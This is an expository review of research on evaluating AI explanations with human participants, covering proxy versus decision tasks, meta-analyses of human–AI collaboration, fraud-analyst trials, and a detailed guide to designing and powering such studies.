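Researchers often assume that people can read formal specifications, which state in logical notation what a robot must and must not do. For example, signal temporal logic can express the rule that a robot's height must stay below 1.69 from second 470 to second 491. The assumption seems to rest on every symbol having an exact meaning. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers that claimed people can read temporal logic and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

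Siu and colleagues then ran the missing experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom knew formal methods well. Each participant saw 30 specifications for a team in a simple game of capture the flag and decided whether each was valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed it would win. If not, they said whether obeying it was impossible or some permitted plan would lose. They were right 45% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so anyone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

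Participants did lean towards answering "valid". They usually recognised the valid specifications but missed most of those that allowed the team to lose, which are the ones a safety check is meant to catch. They may have stopped once they found one winning plan instead of searching for a losing one. They preferred specifications written in English to formulas or decision trees, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

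Participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but the researchers judged the difference too small to matter in practice, so confidence gave almost no warning of errors. Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat better and were highly confident, but about equally so whether they were right or wrong. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, by contrast, people averaged 2.95 on a four-point confidence scale when they had identified the bird correctly and 2.32 when they had not. Averaging confidence over all answers would hide this difference between the two experiments.

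More practice of the kind teachers recommend did not clearly improve accuracy. In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had some participants draw routes that obeyed a specification before judging it, with or without feedback on whether the routes were allowed. Accuracy was 67% with feedback, 66% without it and 62% for people who drew no routes. There were now only two possible answers, so guessing would have given 50%. The differences were not significant, and drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points. The accuracy figures also leave out eight people who gave up, so they probably overstate how well people understand the specifications.

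### When ratings are the right measure

Some claims are about people's experience, which only those people can report. Researchers who claim that their explanations are less tiring to read, or that rejected applicants find them respectful, should ask the readers or applicants. A prediction test wouldn't settle either question. Ratings also matter because people may stop using a tool they dislike, however much they could learn from its explanations.

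Preferences are a good way to choose between versions that work equally well. Siu and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between formats, so a designer could reasonably use the English version because people liked it more. But this preference does not show that people understood the English version.

Participants' comments can also reveal faults that don't show up in test results. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, the two groups that drew routes were almost equally accurate, but eight people in the group without feedback said they found the task confusing or frustrating, compared with one in the group with feedback.

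Ratings from specialists may be more informative than those from lay people. *Beyond Satisfaction* cites evidence that subjective measures work better when the raters are experts in the task, and a radiologist can tell whether an explanation uses the wrong medical term or a heatmap covers the wrong organ. But this advantage may not hold when specialists judge their own understanding, since the formal-methods specialists knew the notation and still could not tell which of their answers were wrong.

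## Whether explanations improve decisions

People who understand a model can predict its advice, but to decide well with its help they must also recognise when the advice is wrong. That usually takes knowledge of the case as well as the model. A loan officer might learn that a model rejects everyone with less than two years in a job and still not know which of those applicants would have repaid. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing a simple model's weights helped people predict its output but not correct its mistakes.

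Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. For a yes-or-no decision, the two determine how accurate a person is with the AI's help:

accuracy = a × f + (1 − a) × r,

where a is the share of cases the AI gets right, f is the share of its right recommendations that the person follows, and r is the share of its wrong ones that she rejects. Over-reliance lowers r and under-reliance lowers f. An explanation that only makes the AI more persuasive raises f and lowers r, so it can help with a good AI and do harm with a poor one.

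### The same explanations on two tasks

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations that do well on a proxy task also do well when people make decisions. Participants saw photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers either by showing four plates it classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

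In the proxy experiment, a simulatability task, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation with its explanation and gave their own answer. Everyone in these groups saw both kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session.

| Result | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
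| Proxy task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Decision task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task: preferred this version | 37% | 63% |

People preferred the similar plates on the proxy task but the ingredient list on the decision task. The proxy task results also did not indicate that the ingredient list would lead to more over-reliance. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the photograph with the similar plates could see the mistake.

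By the formula above, the two versions gave almost the same overall accuracy, 74% for the similar plates and 73% for the ingredient list. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same behaviour would have given 77% and 79%, so the ingredient list would have come out ahead. (This is only an illustration, because people might behave differently with a better AI, and the three-point difference on right recommendations was not significant.)

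Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because the proxy task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can skip it. When they asked 11 people to think aloud during the decision task, eight preferred the similar plates, as people had on the proxy task. Talking may have made them pay attention, but 11 people, mostly graduate students, are too few to be sure.

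This experiment is also a case where explanations helped. People got 74% right with explanations, 68% with recommendations alone and 46% with no AI. The p-value of 0.02 overstates the evidence for the six-point gain, because the test treated about 2,000 answers as independent when only 19 people had received recommendations without explanations. But the researchers report that they repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Even so, people would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation without reading the explanation.

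### Pooling the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

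The analysis covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. One experiment can supply several effect sizes, for instance by testing several kinds of explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) mistakenly describes the analysis as covering 370 studies.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference. The gain over people alone was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. If the two sets of results are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about ±0.17, which is compatible with a small average benefit from explanations but not a medium one.

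Whether people or the AI did the task better alone mattered more. In one set of experiments with the same interface, people were 81% accurate at classifying birds and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. They advise researchers to put less effort into explanations and more into dividing the work between people and AI.

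In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) then used AI agents to carry out a much larger analysis, limited to generative AI. In the results of 26 October 2026, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
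| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |
| Gain over people alone, by explanation | 0.62 with, 0.65 without | Larger with (p = 0.002) |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so both results could be right. A generative model can explain itself in ordinary sentences, which may be more useful to people than the feature attributions common in older studies. But *AutoAnalysis* tested many study characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons, and it presents these results as exploratory. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, and the researchers want larger audits, including audits of how the agents coded characteristics such as explanations.

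### Why a difference between studies is weak evidence

Experiments that include explanations can differ from other experiments in many ways, and any of these differences can produce a gap or hide one. In the 2024 analysis, the gain over people alone averaged 0.74 where the AI was better than people and 0.40 where people were better. Suppose explanations have no effect at all, but 80% of the results with explanations come from tasks where the AI is better, compared with 50% of the results without. The averages would then be

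0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.67 with explanations, and
0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.57 without.

Explanations would seem to add 0.10 only because of the tasks researchers chose. The 80% and 50% figures are hypothetical. The opposite imbalance would hide a real benefit, so the same doubt applies to both the 2024 and 2026 results.

Randomly assigning who sees explanations within an experiment avoids this problem. Both groups have the same task and the same AI, and their members differ only by chance, which a statistical test can allow for. Such an experiment also makes the right comparison, between AI advice with an explanation and the same advice without one. The two meta-analyses instead pooled comparisons with people alone or the AI alone, then checked whether the results were larger where there were explanations.

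*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for the weak results in the 2024 data. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition where people learned the right answer after each case. When people received explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they received both, the estimate favoured the combination (g = +0.30), but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback made no clear difference when there were no explanations.

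An effect of feedback is plausible, because someone who never finds out whether the AI was right has little chance of learning what its explanations look like when it is wrong. But the evidence again comes from comparing studies, and none of the experiments randomly assigned feedback. The estimate for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 effect sizes. Berger and colleagues' figures imply 172 effect sizes with explanations, while the original analysis lists 142 from the same data.

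### How much an explanation could be worth

When an experiment finds no benefit, the explanation may be useless, or there may have been no room for improvement in the task. Guo and colleagues use decision theory to separate these possibilities. They describe a task by the relevant unknown fact, the available actions, and a score for each combination of fact and action. In their example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not ordering one scores a fixed amount in between, here 0.5.

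Suppose 40% of patients have a disease. A scan divides them into two equal groups, one with a 70% risk and the other with a 10% risk. Without explanations, doctors order a biopsy for 80% of the high-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group. With explanations, they do so for 90% and 10%.

| Decision-maker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner who knows only the overall risk, and so never orders a biopsy | 0.50 |
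| Doctors without explanations | 0.54 |
| Doctors with explanations | 0.57 |
| Ideal reasoner who sees the scan | 0.60 |

The theoretic value is the most anyone could gain from information about the individual case, here 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. It depends on the task, not the explanation. If it is close to zero, no explanation can measurably improve decisions by helping people tell cases apart.

The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people's own decisions don't already capture. To find it, researchers calculate how well an ideal reasoner could score using only the doctors' decisions. In this example, the reasoner can do no better than copy those decisions and score 0.54, which leaves 0.06 to gain.

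The behavioural value is the causal effect of showing people the explanation, which researchers estimate with a randomised experiment. Here it is 0.57 − 0.54 = 0.03, which is half of the possible gain. If doctors could have gained 0.30, the same 0.03 would be only a tenth of the possible gain.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Guo and colleagues also prove that most explanations are worthless to an ideal reasoner. Let x be the input, ŷ the model's prediction and s the unknown fact, such as whether the patient has the disease. Methods like LIME and SHAP compute the explanation z from x and ŷ alone. Someone who already has x and ŷ therefore learns nothing further about s from z:

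p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ).

Her probabilities stay the same, so her best action does too. Similarly, someone who has a list of numbers and can add learns nothing new from being told the total. LIME's random sampling doesn't change this, because random noise carries no information about the patient.

By the same argument, an ideal reasoner who sees everything the model sees, and knows how inputs relate to outcomes, has no use for the model's prediction either. The theorem therefore allows explanations to help in practice, but only if they make information easier to use for people who fall short of the ideal, or reveal some of the model's input to people who lack it. For example, a doctor who hasn't seen a blood test could learn something about it from an explanation that mentions it.

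In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman describes how an explanation might improve a decision by letting a person compare the model's use of the input with her own idea of what matters. A reader objected that the score used to judge the decision can leave out some of the person's values. Suppose an AI counsellor advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it, and explains that the department mistreats women. She might enrol anyway out of indignation. Her decision is probably worse when scored by regret, but that score ignores something she cares about. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the score is wrong.

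### Two studies with people and an audit without them

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. In the other, they judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted by LIME | +10 (7 to 13) |
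| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted at random | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | Between 0 and +1 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | Between −2 and 0 |

The framework accounts for the difference between the tasks. When people tried to spot fake reviews, their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left much room for improvement. For the book and beer reviews, the explanations added almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions already contained. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted the poor result before anyone ran the experiment. That would be useful, but they already knew the result, and two experiments are a small test.

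Random highlighting, a placebo explanation, produced most of the benefit that LIME did, perhaps because it made people read more carefully. Without that comparison, a researcher could easily have credited the whole ten-point gain to what LIME revealed about the model.

The upper limits in this reanalysis are also less firm than the theorem implies. Every review is different, so an ideal reasoner who had seen the answers would score perfectly by recognising each text. To prevent this, the researchers grouped similar reviews and calculated what the ideal reasoner could learn from the group alone. But the participants read the full reviews, and the researchers concede that people who see more detail than the ideal reasoner could in principle outperform it.

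For the model-auditing task, Guo and colleagues trained two language models on online comments, one with toxic comments included and one without. The auditor saw an input and between one and five of the most important sparse autoencoder features, then judged whether the model had been trained on toxic comments. The theoretic value of the features levelled off at three. The auditor's accuracy rose by 2 percentage points with three features and by 4 with five, so much of the available information went unused.

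However, the auditor was another language model, Qwen3-14B, so the result doesn't show how much a person would gain from the features.

### Trials with fraud analysts

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on professional fraud analysts doing their own job at the company Feedzai. The analysts reviewed real transactions in three stages. They first saw only the transaction data, then also the score from a model the company had deployed, and finally also an explanation of that score from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter.

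Analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they had only the data. The model's score made them faster but much less accurate. All three kinds of explanation recovered some of the lost accuracy, but not all of it. Analysts liked LIME least, probably because its explanations varied so little from case to case.

Whether explanations helped therefore depended on the comparison. By these results, if a company already shows analysts the score because it needs quick decisions, adding explanations would be an improvement. If it wants the most accurate decisions and has the time, it should show neither the score nor explanations. A paper that reported only the second and third stages would not have shown that analysts were most accurate without either.

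*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to match the analysts' working conditions more closely and found no evidence that the explanations were useful. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reports that none of the three methods improved decisions compared with showing the score alone. The earlier trial had found a partial benefit, and Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the contradiction to design choices that look trivial. Half of the transactions in the earlier trial were fraudulent, which may be far from the share that analysts normally see.

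Researchers have also looked for ways to screen explanations before taking up analysts' time. Chen and Talwalkar describe training a model to detect fraud from the transaction, the score and the explanation, to see whether these contain enough information to improve decisions. The results agreed with those of the negative trial. Guo and colleagues object that measuring the information in an explanation does not capture its full potential. For example, a warning that the scoring model is often wrong provides little information about any one transaction, but it could still prompt an analyst to use her own knowledge.

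### Help that fits the task

Chen and Talwalkar tested highlights on a task that imitated matching submitted papers to reviewers, in which participants picked the text that best fitted a summary. Participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods made significantly worse decisions than those who saw only the model's score, although most believed the highlights helped. In one example, SHAP failed to highlight the mention of rising river levels, the detail that distinguished the right article. The researchers then designed highlights for the task that marked similar passages in the two texts, and these led to better decisions than the score alone. However, because these highlights describe only the texts, they do not explain the model.

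Explanations can also help people decide better later, without the AI. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 628 people to five groups for a task about recommending exercise. One group saw ordinary explanations, which listed everything in favour of the AI's choice. Another saw contrastive explanations, which covered only the points on which the AI's choice differed from a prediction of what a typical person would choose.

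People who saw these explanations, which contrasted the AI's choice with a predicted human choice, improved their own skill at the task significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations. Their decisions while using the AI were no less accurate. People seemed to learn less when the contrast was with a random alternative, but the difference was only marginally significant. A fifth group made an initial choice before seeing the contrast. They learned about as much as those who saw a predicted choice, but felt less competent and less in control.

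This experiment provides stronger evidence of a benefit than either meta-analysis because the researchers assigned the explanations at random, though it covers one task and only short-term learning. It also tested several kinds of help together. The explanations drew on a separate model of how people think, and a language model added common-sense knowledge about exercise, so people may have learned more about exercise than about the AI.

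## How to design a human study of explanations

Random assignment does not make up for the wrong participants, a weak comparison group or too few answers to detect an effect. Audits of published studies suggest that these faults are common.

### What the audits found

Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the user studies in the 607 papers they examined lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a baseline or placebo explanations. Most also poorly represented real users and real applications.

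Suh and colleagues found more basic gaps in the 128 papers that had tested their explanations on people. Thirteen didn't state the number of participants, and three gave only an approximate number. Many didn't report the participants' expertise or their relationship to the authors, so a reader can't rule out that they were colleagues who wanted the method to succeed. Many papers tested students when the intended users were pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts, and some tested only two or three experts. The questions were often leading, such as asking participants to choose between the new explanation and one with grammatical errors or obvious flaws in its logic.

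Peters and Carman, in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 220 user studies published between 2012 and July 2022.

| Finding | Studies |
|---|---|
| Gave no reason for the sample size | 194 of 220 (88%) |
| Reported no power analysis (quantitative studies only) | 111 of 126 (88%) |
| Drew conclusions about people or users in general | 150 of 220 (68%) |
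| Tested lay users without evidence of asking about technical background | 107 of 152 (70%) |

The 68% comes from a strict rule that counted a paper if it had even one broad sentence in its abstract, results, discussion or conclusion. A sentence such as "Users prefer diverse explanations" may just be shorthand for "our participants preferred them". However, Peters and Carman left out studies that had five or fewer participants or did not state a number, so the audit misses some of the weakest work. With preprints included, they found no evidence that quantitative papers with broader conclusions had larger samples (p = 0.061), but among peer-reviewed papers alone the link was significant (p = 0.027).

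### The claim and the people it covers

Suppose a team claims that the explanations from its model, which warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), make the model understandable to nurses. This claim is too vague to test. A testable version is that hospital nurses who study 20 past patients with explanations can then predict the model's warnings for new patients more accurately than nurses who study the same patients without explanations. This version specifies the users, their task, and the comparison group.

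The claim determines who should take part, so a claim about nurses should be tested with nurses. If the team tests online workers instead, recruiting 2,000 of them rather than 200 makes the result more precise for online workers but still doesn't test the claim about nurses. A power analysis shows only that a study can detect an effect in the kind of people it recruited, although Peters and Carman treat a justified sample size as support for a broad conclusion. Whether the effect extends to other people depends on how they differ from the participants.

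Researchers therefore need to measure the differences most likely to matter. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports that 71% of its participants had less than moderate familiarity with AI, and 81% had less than moderate familiarity with applying for a credit limit, the subject of the experiment. These figures help readers judge how far the results might apply to bank staff. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), 94% of participants expressed at least moderate trust in AI, so its findings may not hold for people who distrust it.

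Expertise is harder to record. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests recording years of experience and certifications, but notes that these may not reflect what someone knows. In the sepsis experiment, a short test on reading vital signs would be more informative than job titles.

Responses to explanations probably also differ between cultures. Peters and Carman, in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, cite psychological research showing that people from Western and non-Western countries explain things differently. Most of the more than 200 user studies they reviewed sampled only Western populations but drew conclusions about people more generally. Few researchers have checked whether those conclusions hold elsewhere.

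Peters and Carman recommend that authors state the limits of their results and consider reporting findings in the past tense, for example "participants preferred" instead of "people prefer". Stating the limits is more useful, since changing the tense helps little if the paper's title still describes the explanations as being for nurses.

### The task

The nurses should predict the model's warnings on new patients without seeing explanations that could give the answers away. If the team instead wants to claim that nurses treat patients better, it needs to test their treatment decisions, since results on prediction tasks have failed to carry over to decisions.

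A prediction task can test more than one kind of knowledge. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 seminar about evaluating explanations, describe three levels: what the system did, why it did it, and what it would do next or in a similar case. A nurse could repeat the stated reason for a warning without knowing whether a slightly lower heart rate would have prevented it. Questions about how the system would respond to changed cases test this third level.

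Stumpf and colleagues also advise checking that an explanation is technically sound before testing it on people. Otherwise, the team can't tell whether a poor result means that nurses failed to understand an accurate explanation or that they understood an inaccurate one. Sokol and Vogt warn that the quality of the model can also skew results. Nurses will find it hard to predict a model that issues warnings almost at random, however well the team explains it.

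### Comparison groups

A group that gets no explanations shows what nurses can do without them. This group has to study the same patients and see the same model outputs as the group with explanations, or the difference between them will include the benefit of seeing examples. Shymanski and colleagues argue that this baseline is too weak, because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will raise satisfaction. Their objection is strongest for studies that rely on ratings. A study that tests understanding still needs this group, because an explanation can leave nurses with a worse understanding than they would have had without one.

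A placebo group receives an empty explanation, such as "The model issued a warning because this patient's readings indicated a risk." It should take about as long to read as the real explanation. A third comparison, with a simpler method, shows whether the new method is worth its complexity. The simpler method could list the three readings furthest from normal, which a spreadsheet can do.

| Comparison with the new explanation | What the difference measures |
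|---|---|
| No explanation | The whole effect of showing it, including any extra attention it prompts |
| Placebo | The effect of the information in it |
| Simple rival | The advantage over a cheap alternative |
| A deliberately less accurate version | Whether accuracy matters to people's understanding |

The last comparison is new. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the correctness of explanations across four levels in an experiment with 200 people. This design directly tests researchers' usual assumption that more faithful explanations produce better understanding. It also avoids a problem with comparing ready-made methods, which usually differ in format and length as well as faithfulness.

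Studies with placebo groups need many participants because the difference to detect is often small. In the fake-review experiment, LIME's highlights beat random ones by only three percentage points. If nurses scored 67% with a placebo and 70% with the real explanation, the team would need about 550 nurses in each group to detect the gap reliably, on the assumptions worked through below. A team that can't recruit that many should say that it has tested the effect of showing the explanation, but doesn't know how much of that effect comes from the content.

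### Assigning explanations at random

Researchers can randomise people, so that each nurse always or never sees explanations, cases, so that each nurse sees explanations for some patients and not others, or groups, such as whole wards. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) reviewed 274 trials of decisions made with help from an algorithm. It found that 189 randomised people, 52 randomised individual decisions and 11 randomised groups of people. Another 21 only compared results before and after the algorithm was introduced, which mixes its effect with the effects of everything else that changed.

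For a claim about learning, randomising people is the safest choice. A nurse who learns from the explanation for one patient that the model relies heavily on lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood in sepsis) will use that knowledge on the next patient, even if no explanation is shown. Randomising cases would therefore hide part of the benefit. Randomising wards makes sense when nurses are likely to discuss the explanations with one another, though the experiment then needs many wards.

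A crossover design, in which each person works both with and without explanations, needs fewer people because it compares each person with themselves. Of the 189 trials that randomised people, 65 used this design. Even if the order is random, people cannot unlearn an explanation, so what they learn from it can affect their later work without explanations. All 274 trials exposed someone to the algorithm more than once, but only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lingered after the help stopped.

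A crossover design is reasonable when an explanation helps only with the case it explains. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) used a crossover to compare several explanations and a no-explanation condition, and adjusted for the analysts' experience and the difficulty of the cases in its statistical model. These adjustments help, but they account only for factors the researchers measured.

### Choosing the cases

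If the sepsis model is right about 90% of patients, a random set of 20 contains two errors on average and has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of containing none. With so few errors, nurses could score well just by judging each patient correctly themselves, so Hase and Bansal made sure that their model was wrong on half of the test items.

The team can likewise draw ten patients at random from those the model got right and ten from those it got wrong, and report the two results separately. It can then weight them to match real use. If nurses predict 80% of the model's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, they score 65% on the balanced test, but would score

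0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%

on ordinary patients.

This weighting assumes that nurses behave the same way whatever the mix of right and wrong advice. That is reasonable when they only predict the model's output, but doubtful when they decide whether to follow it, because people who keep seeing wrong advice start to ignore the model. For decision tasks, it is better to keep the error rate close to the real one and use more cases.

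The researchers should publish the rule for choosing cases, along with the cases themselves if privacy allows. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* notes that many studies describe their data too poorly for anyone to compare results. Replications are also scarce, as Nava Tintarev observed in a talk recorded by Stumpf and colleagues. Shared software could make replication easier, and *WebXAII* (2025) offers an open-source web framework for such experiments.

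### One outcome, fixed in advance

The primary outcome is the measure used to decide whether the claim has passed. In the sepsis experiment, it is the share of the model's outputs that nurses predict correctly. If a team tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% level and explanations affect none of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Preregistration makes the choice credible because the team publishes the sample size, the outcome and the analysis before it collects any data. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) points out that machine learning conferences do not require this, and that the checklist authors complete for NeurIPS does not mention it. The paper proposes that conferences require researchers who submit field experiments to declare whether they preregistered. Honest researchers can do this in one sentence, and there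 is no good reason to limit the requirement to field experiments.

Secondary outcomes are still worth collecting. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both how well people think they understand and how well they actually do, with a confidence rating for each question. Comparing perceived with actual understanding reveals overconfidence. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* reviewed 97 papers, and only nine appear in its lists for both kinds of understanding. Stumpf and colleagues also suggest analysing each question separately, because an average can hide the one question everybody gets wrong. With 20 questions, though, one would probably look significant by chance, so these results are better treated as hypotheses to test in another experiment.

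Before using a questionnaire, researchers should test whether each question measures what it is supposed to measure. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) notes that very few studies of human-computer interaction test this. Answers to a question about trust, for instance, could reflect how much people like the interface.

### How many people

Suppose nurses predict 60% of the model's outputs without explanations, and the team would consider a rise to 70% worthwhile. For 80% power (four chances in five of detecting that rise) and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent answers needed in each group is

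n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the improvement, so halving the improvement to five points raises n to about 1,470.

These answers don't have to come from 353 people, but 20 answers from one nurse are worth less than 20 answers from 20 nurses, since a nurse who is good at the task tends to get most of them right. If each person gives m answers and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the required number of answers grows by the design effect:

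design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 20 answers per nurse and a correlation of 0.1 between a nurse's answers, the team must multiply the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Each group then needs 353 × 2.9 ≈ 1,024 answers, or about 52 nurses. Four groups (new explanation, no explanation, placebo and rival explanation) would need 208 nurses.

| Answers per person | People per group if ρ = 0.1 | People per group if ρ = 0.3 |
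|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99 | 156 |
| 10 | 68 | 131 |
| 20 | 52 | 119 |
| 50 | 42 | 111 |
| 100 | 39 | 109 |

Lengthening sessions to ask each person more questions soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.1, a study needs at least 36 people, however many questions each one answers, and fatigue would make matters worse. *Power contours* (2019), from experimental psychology, recommends plotting power against the number of people and the number of trials per person, so that researchers can see where extra trials add little power.

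The trials of algorithmic assistance that randomised people had a median of about 100 participants and 25 decisions each. With two equal groups and ρ = 0.1, a trial of that size would have roughly 80% power to detect a rise from 60% to 70%, and would often miss a smaller one.

*Explanation Navigator* used a standard calculator and a conventional "medium" effect, which gave 53 people for each of six conditions. The calculation was for comparing group averages, but the researchers analysed individual answers with a more complex model, so the planned power is only approximate. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* based its sample size on the model used in its analysis. The researchers fitted that model to a pilot with 57 people, used it to simulate experiments with up to 500, and found that 300 gave more than 80% power. However, they also took the assumed effect from the pilot. Effects measured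 on 57 people are uncertain, and if the pilot overestimated this one by chance, the main experiment would be too small. It is better to use the pilot to estimate ρ and have the team set the effect by deciding what improvement would matter to nurses.

### Cases are a sample too

The calculation so far covers only variation among nurses. The team also wants its findings to apply to patients who weren't in the test, and explanations may help with some patients and mislead about others. Suppose the benefit averages ten points across all patients, with a standard deviation of 20 points between patients (an invented figure). If every nurse judges the same 20 patients, the choice of patients adds a standard error of 20/√20, or 4.5 points. Power falls from 80% to about 40%, and even an unlimited number of nurses would raise it only to about 61%.

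If each nurse instead gets 20 patients drawn at random from a pool of 100, power recovers to almost 70% with the same number of nurses and answers.

Ignoring the patients in the analysis does more damage still. If explanations had no benefit on average but varied this much between patients, an analysis that allowed only for differences among nurses would report a significant effect about 22% of the time instead of 5%. A mixed-effects model avoids this by treating both nurses and patients as samples:

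log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁E + uᵢ + vⱼ + wⱼE.

Here p is the probability that nurse i predicts the model correctly for patient j, and E is 1 if she studied explanations and 0 if she did not. The term uᵢ is her general skill, vⱼ is how easy the patient is, and wⱼ is how much more or less than average the explanations help with that patient. The main result is b₁, the average effect of the explanations. *Explanation Navigator* included terms like uᵢ and vⱼ but not wⱼ, so in its model some questions can be harder than others, but explanations help equally with every question in a category.

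Studies with few raters can also lack the statistical power to detect real differences. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated experiments in which people rate computer-generated text, with variation among both raters and items. The most common design at a leading language-processing conference in 2019 had three raters and 100 items. With typical variation, this design had too little power unless the difference between systems was at least a fifth of the rating scale.

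### Reading a null result

Suppose that 52 nurses per group score 66% with explanations and 62% without, and the difference is not significant. The 95% confidence interval, counting only the variation among nurses, runs from about −3 to +11 points. It includes the ten-point improvement that the team was looking for, so the team can't conclude that explanations made no difference.

With 300 nurses per group and scores of 63% and 62%, the interval would run from about −2 to +4 points. The team could then conclude that the explanations don't help enough, at least on these cases, but only if it had set five points as the smallest worthwhile improvement before seeing the data.

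A study may find a precise null result because the task left no room for improvement, and it is hard to predict whether a task will have this problem. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes an experiment on four categories of breast cancer cells. The researchers had initially thought the task would be difficult enough for explanations to help non-experts. A null result may also occur because participants skipped the explanations, which reading times would reveal. A useful safeguard is an extra group given help that is certain to work, such as the model's main rule in plain words and practice in applying it. If that group doesn't improve either, the problem is with the test.

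Null results are also less likely to reach readers. According to the same 2021 paper, the publishing culture in AI discourages large user studies of existing methods, especially when the methods fail, because such studies contain no new method.

### Interviews and small expert studies

The team may be unable to recruit two hundred nurses. With two groups of ten nurses, each nurse giving 20 answers, it could reliably detect only a rise from 60% to about 81%. If a gain that large is implausible, the experiment is hardly worth running, and interviews would be a better use of the nurses' time.

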